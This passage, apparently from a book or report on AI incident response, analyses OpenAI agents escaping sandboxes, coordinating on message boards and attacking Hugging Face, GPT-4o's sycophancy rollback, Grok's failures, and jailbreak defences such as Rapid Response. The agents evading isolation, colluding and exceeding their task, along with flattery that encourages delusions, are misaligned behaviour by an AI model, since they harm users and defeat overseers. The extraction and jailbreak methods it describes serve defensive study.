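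Staff would notice in time, the argument had assumed. In fact they noticed several times before the attack, but missed the attack itself.

### What the 5 July response treated as the problem

The responders treated the problem as the compromise of one piece of software, and they handled that problem well. They found the administrator-level access on the day they opened the incident, removed the shared credential that had helped the agents get it, blocked the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw within a day. These steps were worth taking, and OpenAI would deserve more criticism if it had skipped them.

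But the response left the claims about isolation unexamined. The fixes dealt with how agents had taken over the package service, but not with whether a shared service connected to the internet could keep agents isolated at all. According to OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the broader implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood" at the time.

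Wijk and colleagues understand that the service was never explicitly designed to keep its users apart, so even a version with no known flaws would have been weak evidence that agents couldn't communicate. The barrier to the internet was only as strong as the software, and the agents had just shown they could find flaws in it that its makers didn't know about. They got out again in July through a different flaw.

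The response also did not change the model. Rebuilding the service wiped the old message board, but the agents could make another. OpenAI says the agents that set up the new board came from an internal research model, which had been in training while the old board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI's later review of the training records found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model and had sometimes earned the agents a reward.

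Nobody fixed the assumption that someone would notice a problem, either. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but didn't run them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That result is probably somewhat flattering, because the company ran the test after it knew what to look for. Even so, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so somebody reading along would have had a fair chance of stopping them.

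OpenAI had more drastic options. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running, denied the sandboxes all outbound network access, and then removed the package service from that environment. It could presumably have done much of this on 5 July, though that would have delayed some research. Or it could have resumed only the tests it was prepared to run without assuming the sandboxes were isolated. Either would have given it time to find out what the agents had been doing since May.

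IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes missed warnings and gaps in monitoring and governance. This fits the late-May observation, which did not reach the right people, but it fits 5 July less well. On that day the company received a warning and quickly opened an incident, investigated and made repairs. A faster response of the same kind would have restarted the evaluations sooner.

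### What the investigations found

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to an unlucky combination of factors. Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. The research model rarely gave up, and OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products permit. Agents stuck on a task looked for ways around it, found one another, and began adopting one another's goals. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

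OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in its technical report, but a "warning shot" in the summary published the same day. Both could be true, but a warning shot should lower confidence much more than an outlier. The contributing conditions, at least, weren't rare. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for working with other agents, and the message boards went back to May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

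OpenAI's claim that the incident has limited implications for its products is better supported. After the incident, it measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The experiments are preliminary and OpenAI ran them itself, but they suggest that the incident undermined the safety argument for internal testing much more than the one for releasing ChatGPT, which has safeguards that the tests had left out.

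Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they had wrongly concluded that it would check how they got their answers. OpenAI's first account was that the agents broke in to obtain the test solutions, but the investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up their board. A repair that better protected the answers would therefore not have stopped them.

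They also found that, of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, and that agents did so while recognising in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Cotra, who has spent years thinking about such risks, called the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The notes on the message board could already have shown OpenAI in May that the claims about isolation were false, but only the attack showed that hundreds of agents would join an attack on another company.

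The investigation leaves the 5 July decision largely unexamined. By agreement, the three investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies, and they saw only one agent's transcript from before the service was rebuilt. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, although they say they disclosed any important removal. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they acknowledge that they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. What is publicly known about the restart on 7 July therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

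### The objection from hindsight

The warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight. On 5 July the responders had a broken service and plenty of evidence about how it had broken. They had no attack on another company to explain, and the route that agents would use three days later depended on a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Large companies get many security alerts, most of which reveal no serious problem, and stopping all research to rethink assumptions after each one would leave little time for research.

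This is a good defence against the charge that OpenAI's staff should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face, which Cotra didn't foresee either. But it is a much weaker defence of leaving the isolation claims alone, because the claims had already failed by 5 July and revising them required no foresight. An internal team had seen them fail in late May, and responders had described the message board and the route through the network on 27 June, a week before the outage. Several researchers at OpenAI also told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May.

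OpenAI says that neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible on 5 July, and there is no reason to disbelieve this. It shifts the fault from those leaders to how the company passed information to them, but the company still decided to restart. OpenAI seems unsure how much to concede. It writes in the technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the summary that they "should have".

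A fair judgment of OpenAI should rely only on what it knew on 7 July. Even then, a careful person could have asked why anyone still believed the agents were isolated. The answer would have been that OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about and that three escape attempts had failed the day before. That was weak evidence for a test that deliberately switched off most other safeguards, with agents that had just found a new flaw in the barrier.

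## What happened when GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025?

In April 2025, fifteen months before the Hugging Face break-in, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could see the fault. OpenAI edited the system prompt, then rolled the model back, then explained in public why its checks had missed the problem. Because it took these steps one at a time and wrote about them fairly candidly, we can see what each one repaired.

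### From the launch to the rollback

OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved both the model's intelligence and its personality. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned better handling of memories and of science and maths problems. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update went to ChatGPT but not to the API, which outside developers use to run a model from their own software. Outsiders therefore couldn't easily run automated tests on it, and much of the public evidence consists of screenshots.

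Screenshots showed GPT-4o flattering its users. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. VentureBeat (2025) describes another who proposed selling excrement on a stick; the model called the idea genius and worth a $30,000 investment. A third pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

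OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, 27 April, it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman said on Tuesday that free users already had the old version back and that paying users would have it later that day. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that night and a longer one on Friday 2 May.

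### What the prompt edit changed

OpenAI did not publish the two system prompts, but a well-known jailbreaker had extracted both from the model, and Willison (2025) posted a comparison. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone during a conversation and to try to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The new prompt replaced this with a request for warmth and honesty, and the instruction "Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery."

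The edit removed an instruction that might have caused the flattery and added one that forbade it. If the old wording had been the cause, removing it would have repaired the fault. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model's design, initially suggested something like this when he wrote that OpenAI had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote.

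OpenAI later confirmed that the line about matching the user's vibe did not cause the flattery. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt long before the flattery became a problem. The edit was therefore a symptom patch, because it instructed the model not to flatter after training had pushed it towards flattery.

OpenAI says the edit was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but gives no measurement of how well it worked. The effect may have been modest. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, said after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully, VentureBeat reports. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, argued that changing the prompt can't reverse sycophancy learned in training, because it is stored in the weights. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, also says that prompts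 influence a model's output less than further training does.

Even a modest improvement was worth making on Sunday night, since most users would otherwise have had the unmodified update for another day. The prompt edit would have done more damage if OpenAI had stopped there because of McLaughlin's diagnosis. The company might then have kept the faulty weights in service with a better prompt, leaving users with a model that flattered them a little less obviously.

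### How the training went wrong

In its 2 May explanation, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to training. After a model has learned to produce text, OpenAI trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like that sort of reply. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts.

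The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user submits a weak business plan and the model drafts two replies. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on expected user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal makes up 90% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever user approval makes up more than 37.5% of the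 total, even though nobody has changed either signal or decided that flattery is good.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". Other possible causes included fresher data and better use of memory, the feature that carries facts about a user between conversations. Memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a simpler account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They report that teams met on the Monday and found that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

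OpenAI did not have to wait for any of this before rolling back the update. A developer can return to an older version without knowing what is wrong with the new one, which is much of the appeal of a rollback. McLaughlin's mistaken diagnosis therefore did OpenAI very little harm.

### The argument for launching

OpenAI did not write a safety case for the update, or at least has not published one, but its account makes the reasoning fairly easy to reconstruct. The top claim was that the new version was fit to be the default for about 500 million people a week, which included behaving as the Model Spec requires. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, that it has an entire section on the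 subject.

The company's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. They covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but no test used to approve releases measured sycophancy. So the results could be accurate and still give no reason to believe the model wasn't sycophantic. This gap in the tests is an undercutting defeater, like the ten-message limit in the chatbot example.

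The update also seemed to do well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people preferred the replies of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and was now using their approval as evidence that the training had gone well. A model that had learned to flatter would be expected to pass this test, so the test had the same bias as the training and wasn't an independent check on it.

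The safety tests had a different gap. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime, though OpenAI also tested the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. But a person who asks an innocent question and gets dangerous encouragement isn't a malicious user. OpenAI used tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to stop a release.

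OpenAI relied on two assumptions when it based the decision on these results. The first was that changes that had looked beneficial individually would remain so in combination. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model, but with the tests just described, so it was unlikely to notice if the changes interacted to produce flattery. The second assumption was about how people used the product. OpenAI writes that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, and that it had seen much less of this use a year earlier. This assumption may well have been reasonable when the company adopted it.

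The remaining check was a "vibe check", as the company calls it, in which experienced staff talk to the model at length before each launch. Some of them said that the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed that impression against the good numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and that three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal objection.

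The complaint that the model was "slightly off" was a good reason for OpenAI to test for sycophancy before launching. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. In OpenAI's defence, the complaint was weak evidence against a favourable experiment, and a company that delayed every release a tester disliked would release very little. But OpenAI could have run a sycophancy test without refusing to launch.

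### Did the rollback restore the argument?

The version that OpenAI brought back, known internally as GG, dated from late March. The 27 March release notes, reproduced in *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2025), describe a model that is more intuitive and collaborative and follows instructions better, but do not mention sycophancy. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process only after the rollback, so GG's launch process could not have included them.

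Unlike HH, GG had been used by hundreds of millions of people for about a month without a comparable outcry. That is decent evidence that GG was less blatantly sycophantic, and restoring it clearly helped. The lack of outcry is much weaker evidence about rarer or less visible harm. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

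There were also signs that GG had a milder form of the same fault. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries confirm that these included GG. They report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate.

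Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before HH came out, and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Returning to GG could not have been expected to fix that weakness. The case shows that dangerous conversations were happening before OpenAI released HH, though it does not show that either update caused his death.

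OpenAI also changed the system prompt of the model that stayed in production, so the restored version differed slightly from the one people had used in March. The change probably helped a little. But OpenAI had removed the worst version without yet having a good argument for its replacement, and was relying instead on untested weights, a new prompt and the absence of a public outcry.

Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, soon asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* whether the problem had been fixed and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. A test helps only if someone has decided what score is too high, and OpenAI had not published such a limit for GG or HH.

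### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

Rolling back the update alone would have been an inadequate response. In its 2 May post, OpenAI also re-examined how it approved updates, a much broader issue than the complaint about flattery. The post's promises are specific enough to check against what OpenAI has since published or done. The table also draws on OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025), which introduced new test sets for sensitive conversations.

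| Promise | Later evidence | Did OpenAI keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports sycophancy scores, and the October addendum adds a test of emotional reliance | Yes |
| Treat faults in behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics look good | OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 over honesty and unauthorised actions | Yes, at least once |
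| Improve offline tests and A/B experiments | OpenAI measured sycophancy in early A/B tests of GPT-5 and built harder tests resembling real conversations | Yes, in part |
| Test how well models follow the Model Spec | OpenAI revised the Model Spec three times between September and December 2025, but a revised goal is not a test | Unclear |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase for some updates | The release notes from then until May 2026 mention none | Unclear |
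| Give more weight to spot checks | Only people inside the company can tell | Unclear |
| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | OpenAI now describes many small updates, but rarely lists limitations | In part |

The promise about communication is the easiest to check. In March 2026 OpenAI announced an update whose only stated purpose was to improve the tone of follow-up suggestions and cut down on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". Its release notes from a year earlier rarely mentioned changes that minor. In February 2026 OpenAI also disclosed that on 10 January it had reduced how long a model could think before answering, and had reduced one setting by mistake. But while it listed known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, it lists none for five updates to the style or personality of its Instant models between January and May 2026, the kind of change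 that had gone wrong in April 2025.

OpenAI also seems to have become quicker to catch some faults. In June 2025 it rolled back an update to a smaller model, o4-mini, after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. With HH, the company had noticed the problem after a weekend of users posting mocking screenshots. But content flags are better at detecting prohibited material than flattery, so the same monitoring might have missed HH.

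The pressure that helped HH win continued after April. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal and still reject a sycophantic model, but only if it gives the new tests more weight than the kind of usage metric it relied on in April.

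### What later tests found

By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of messages that could draw out flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the faster version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the slower reasoning version scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the faster model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

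The figures from real traffic are more persuasive because nobody wrote those conversations for the test. But OpenAI had used its own measure of sycophancy to train GPT-5. If the tests used a similar measure, the scores could have improved partly because GPT-5 learned to avoid the kinds of sycophancy that the measure detects.

Two months after the rollback, sycophancy was still a problem in GPT-4o and in other models. In June and early July 2025, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, tested GPT-4o, three other OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. One Claude model played the user in long simulated conversations and another graded the results. Sycophancy was a problem to some degree in every model except OpenAI's o3. The worst cases, in which a model encouraged apparently delusional beliefs, were especially common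 in GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

Those worst cases usually developed gradually. The model would first question the delusion and suggest help, then become encouraging after the simulated user ignored its advice for a few turns. Bowman and colleagues caution that their absolute scores mean little because they depend on a rather arbitrary set of 250 opening prompts. They also tested through the API, without the extra instructions and filters that ChatGPT may have.

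That last limitation matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, published by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues in April 2026, tested both GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through the API. The study used 14 prompts about conspiracy theories, mania, psychosis and pseudoscience to start 56 conversations of 20 turns each, with another language model, Kimi K2, playing the user. For the website tests, research assistants copied the messages across by hand. Two of the research assistants scored each reply from 1 to 3 for the strength of eight behaviours, including sycophancy, pushback and referral to outside help.

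On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5, weighted by strength. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn and was more likely to flatter the user than to push back. The sample is small, and the graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 across the individual behaviours). But a threefold difference is large, and the main results held with each grader.

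GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and made only a fortieth as many referrals to help. OpenAI had offered the API version for evaluating the model used in ChatGPT. Most studies rely on that version, so they may have made the chatbot look worse than it was. This could also apply to Anthropic's results for GPT-4o, though the study did not test the same setup.

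On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent and peaked near the end. A tester who stopped after a few messages would have missed GPT-4o's decline. When Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models that October, they found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

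Results for one version also may not hold for the next. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 through the API with a mid-August run of the same prompts from Spiral-Bench, an automated test. In August the chat version showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that GPT-5 came top on the test with 87 points. The chat version's poor August result probably differs from this because OpenAI sells several models under the GPT-5 name.

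OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company had still not released dated, fixed copies of the model's later versions when *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) came out that August. Without such copies, outside researchers cannot run today's tests on HH or on the version OpenAI chose to replace it.

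## Do quick fixes only move the failure elsewhere?

OpenAI's rollback got rid of the worst flattery, but the version it brought back probably had a milder form of the same fault. Critics of quick fixes would say this is typical. They compare patching to whack-a-mole, the fairground game in which a player hits one toy mole and another pops up from a different hole. The comparison is easy to agree with, so it helps to write it out as an argument:

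1. The inputs that trigger a failure are too many to list.
2. A patch covers only the inputs that somebody has reported.
3. The cause of the failure remains after the patch.
4. Therefore new cases will keep appearing.

Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who study attacks on machine learning systems, have supplied much of the evidence for this view. Peng, Michael and colleagues summarise that evidence in *Rapid Response* (2024) before trying to answer it. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and two co-authors showed that existing attacks, properly tuned, often broke new defences for image-recognition systems. In 2024 Carlini described the result of a decade of work and thousands of papers as "limited progress". Defences for language models have done little better so far, and attackers have publicly broken some leading ones within hours of release.

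Carlini and Tramèr criticised defences meant to stop every attack, whereas a patch is usually meant to do much less. Their results make it plausible that patches only move the failure elsewhere, but don't establish it.

### Are the premises true?

A developer doesn't have to list every triggering input to block them, just as a spam filter can block new messages because they resemble earlier ones. There are too many inputs to list: a ten-word request with five acceptable choices for each word can be phrased in nearly ten million ways. The number of different kinds of triggering input matters more, and there may be fairly few kinds.

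Patches differ in whether they cover more than the reported inputs. A rule that blocks certain words does little else, while a rollback removes everything the update introduced, including faults nobody has noticed yet.

A quick fix often leaves the cause in place. A classifier that blocks bad replies doesn't make the model less likely to write them. Sometimes this matters little, though. A ten-message limit on the self-harm chatbot wouldn't remove its tendency to drift, but conversations would rarely get long enough for that to matter.

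Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need a fourth, that something keeps finding the remaining cases. Attackers search for them deliberately, and the OpenAI agents that got back onto the internet in July 2026 in effect did the same. Ordinary users find them only by accident, and may hardly ever do so if the cases are rare enough.

The conclusion also leaves out how many new cases will appear and how serious they will be. A developer whose tenth fix deals with a fault a hundred times rarer than the first is doing well, while one whose every fix exposes another equally common fault is making no progress, even though both would still receive complaints.

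### Four failures of one chatbot

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions publicly on his social network X and privately on its own website and app. It had four widely reported failures in less than a year, and xAI announced a fix for each. A later failure supports the critics' whack-a-mole argument only if it shares a cause with an earlier one, and not just a product.

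In February 2025, users noticed that Grok was ignoring sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said a rogue employee had instructed it to do so. The company removed the instruction as soon as users began pointing it out, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, a repost of a news report. This stopped the behaviour but evidently didn't prevent another such change.

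On 14 May, Grok began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, blamed another unauthorised change to the system prompt that instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok also expressed doubt about how many Jews the Nazis murdered, which xAI attributed to the same change. The whack-a-mole argument fits this case well, because xAI had removed a bad instruction in February without fixing the process that let someone add it.

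The May fix went further. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. Whoever made the May edit had bypassed the existing review, so stricter checks at least addressed the cause. They may have worked, since xAI attributed later failures to other causes.

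Late on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that Grok's account on X depended on. xAI said the update accidentally gave Grok outdated instructions. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames. xAI said it noticed undesired replies the next morning, but the update had been live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. That would put the shutdown at about three in the afternoon, which was slow given that xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring in May. The company then removed the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

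If xAI's account is right, nobody made an unauthorised change in July. But as in the earlier failures, new instructions went into public use, apparently without anyone first checking what Grok would say when it followed them. The measures reported in May dealt mainly with who could change the prompt and how quickly staff would notice problems afterwards.

One failure then helped to cause another. Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, began giving its surname as "Hitler". It had no surname, so it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme, according to xAI's explanation in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*. Grok 4 had also been searching for Musk's views when users asked for its opinion. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the prompt again to address both problems. On the same day, 15 July, xAI reportedly restored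 an instruction to be "politically incorrect" that it had removed about a week earlier because of the antisemitic posts.

### The images of January 2026

The fourth failure shared little with the others except the product. In late December 2025, many X users found they could ask Grok to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 images Grok generated over about a week. Of those that showed people, 53% showed someone in minimal clothing, and 2% of the images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, according to Gold (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*.

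xAI had long allowed, and sometimes promoted, sexual content that its competitors refuse to generate, so a stray instruction was not to blame for the images. A source told Gold that Musk had resisted guardrails for Grok, and several members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the images spread.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user. xAI also blocked users from generating such images on X in countries where they are illegal (Agarwal, 2026, *Musk's xAI limits Grok's ability to create images on X after backlash*).

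These restrictions probably prevented a lot of harm. One researcher had estimated that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour (The Decoder, *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*), so even a partly effective block could have stopped thousands a day. AI Forensics saw fewer bikini images on X, but found that Grok handled pornographic requests inconsistently there and in private chats on Grok.com (Gold, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*).

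Nine Reuters journalists then tested Grok by uploading clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asking for sexualised versions, often telling the chatbot that the person didn't consent. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) five days later, according to Dagens' *Despite controversies and restrictions, Grok still generates nonconsensual sexualized images*. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, and Reuters couldn't tell what had caused the drop. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta consistently refused similar prompts.

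The failure already existed in private chats before the fix on X, so the fix had not moved it there. *WIRED* had reported in early January that people were making far more graphic images on Grok's website and app. xAI had concentrated on the public account, where everyone could see the results.

In June *WIRED* found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American congresswoman still accessible on Grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Some may predate the restrictions, and those would be better evidence of a failure to remove old deepfakes than of a failure to block new ones. InternetUA's *ШІ Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner said he had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

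The same cause clearly returned only once, between February and May 2025. Linking all the failures requires a broader cause, perhaps that xAI releases changes without properly testing their effects. This is plausible, especially as rival chatbots refused the requests that Grok accepted. But there is little evidence about xAI's internal attitude to safety, and a cause this broad would fit almost any later failure. If this is the right explanation, xAI could have fixed each fault perfectly and still have had the next one.

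### Learning from one example

*Rapid Response* is the best-known attempt to show that patching can get ahead of attacks. Peng and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, accept that no known defence stops every jailbreak. They propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and learn as much as possible from each.

First, the developer finds at least one jailbreak that worked. A language model then writes many imitations of it, keeping the style but changing the harmful request. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation and generated 1,000 imitations for each type of jailbreak. Finally, the developer uses the imitations to build a defence, adding harmless messages so that the defence doesn't block everything.

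Peng and colleagues tested five such defences on GPT-4o and two smaller models, using six published jailbreak strategies. The defences could learn from a familiar form of each strategy, but an altered form appeared only in the test. The altered form simulated an attacker adapting an old method after the developer had blocked it.

The best defence was a small classifier, retrained on the imitations, that screens each message before it reaches the main model. After the developer had seen one successful example of each strategy, this defence cut the success rate of familiar attacks by an average of 99.6% and that of altered attacks by 93.6%. The system refused harmless requests only slightly more often.

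When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, about 12% of attacks still succeeded across the two forms. With the full set of imitations, only about 1.3% did. Another defence, which blocked messages matching certain text patterns, also did well on familiar attacks but deteriorated much more on altered ones.

These results are good evidence against the premise that a patch covers only the reported inputs. A well-built patch based on one report can protect against many attacks that nobody has tried yet. The results also somewhat support the chatbot company's plan to train its classifier on the man's conversation and a few hundred variations, although a month-long conversation is very different from a jailbreak.

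But every altered attack was a variant of a strategy that the defence had already been exposed to, so the headline figures don't measure how well it would work against an entirely new strategy. Anthropic's figure for its new Fable 5 classifier is limited in a similar way, because it covers only the technique that Amazon had reported.

Peng and colleagues also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if not in time to stop the reply. They warn that attackers who know about the method may be able to design new strategies to get around it.

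### What happens with new kinds of attack?

*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a detector could catch an attack it hadn't seen if its training data included similar attacks. A detector trained on only one type of attack could do badly against other types.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports a similar weakness in a detector that its developers kept retraining as new attacks arrived. The test used 2,800 prompts built with attack methods that were new to the detector, and about three-quarters of them drew harmful replies from the target model. A different kind of monitor, designed to isolate the manipulative part of a message, caught four times as many prompts as the detector did. It still did worse on these prompts than on more standard jailbreaks, but it depended less on previous exposure to similar attacks.

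*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It describes a safety filter for a production system, which its developers updated in six rounds as new threats appeared in real traffic. On one of these threats, misinformation about territorial sovereignty, the filter's score rose from about 22 to 99 out of 100 within two rounds. In each round, the developers retrained the filter from scratch on all the data kept so far, and it continued to do well on earlier threats. It also scored between 92 and 97 on three published types of attack that they hadn't used in training.

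The developers reported these results themselves. They required each version to score at least 95 on its new threat before deployment, so the high scores on those threats are partly a result of selection. The filter also kept its earlier gains and handled attacks from outside its training data, which is more informative. It may have done better than the detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* because its training data was more varied, or because the new attacks were more similar to that data. The two studies used different data and attacks, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

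*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now use Rapid Response in production, including in Anthropic's safeguards, and that attackers can corrupt the retraining process.

### When the patch is an instruction

Some quick fixes are trained classifiers, but many are instructions in plain language, such as the line that told GPT-4o to avoid flattery. The model can misread such an instruction or fail to follow it.

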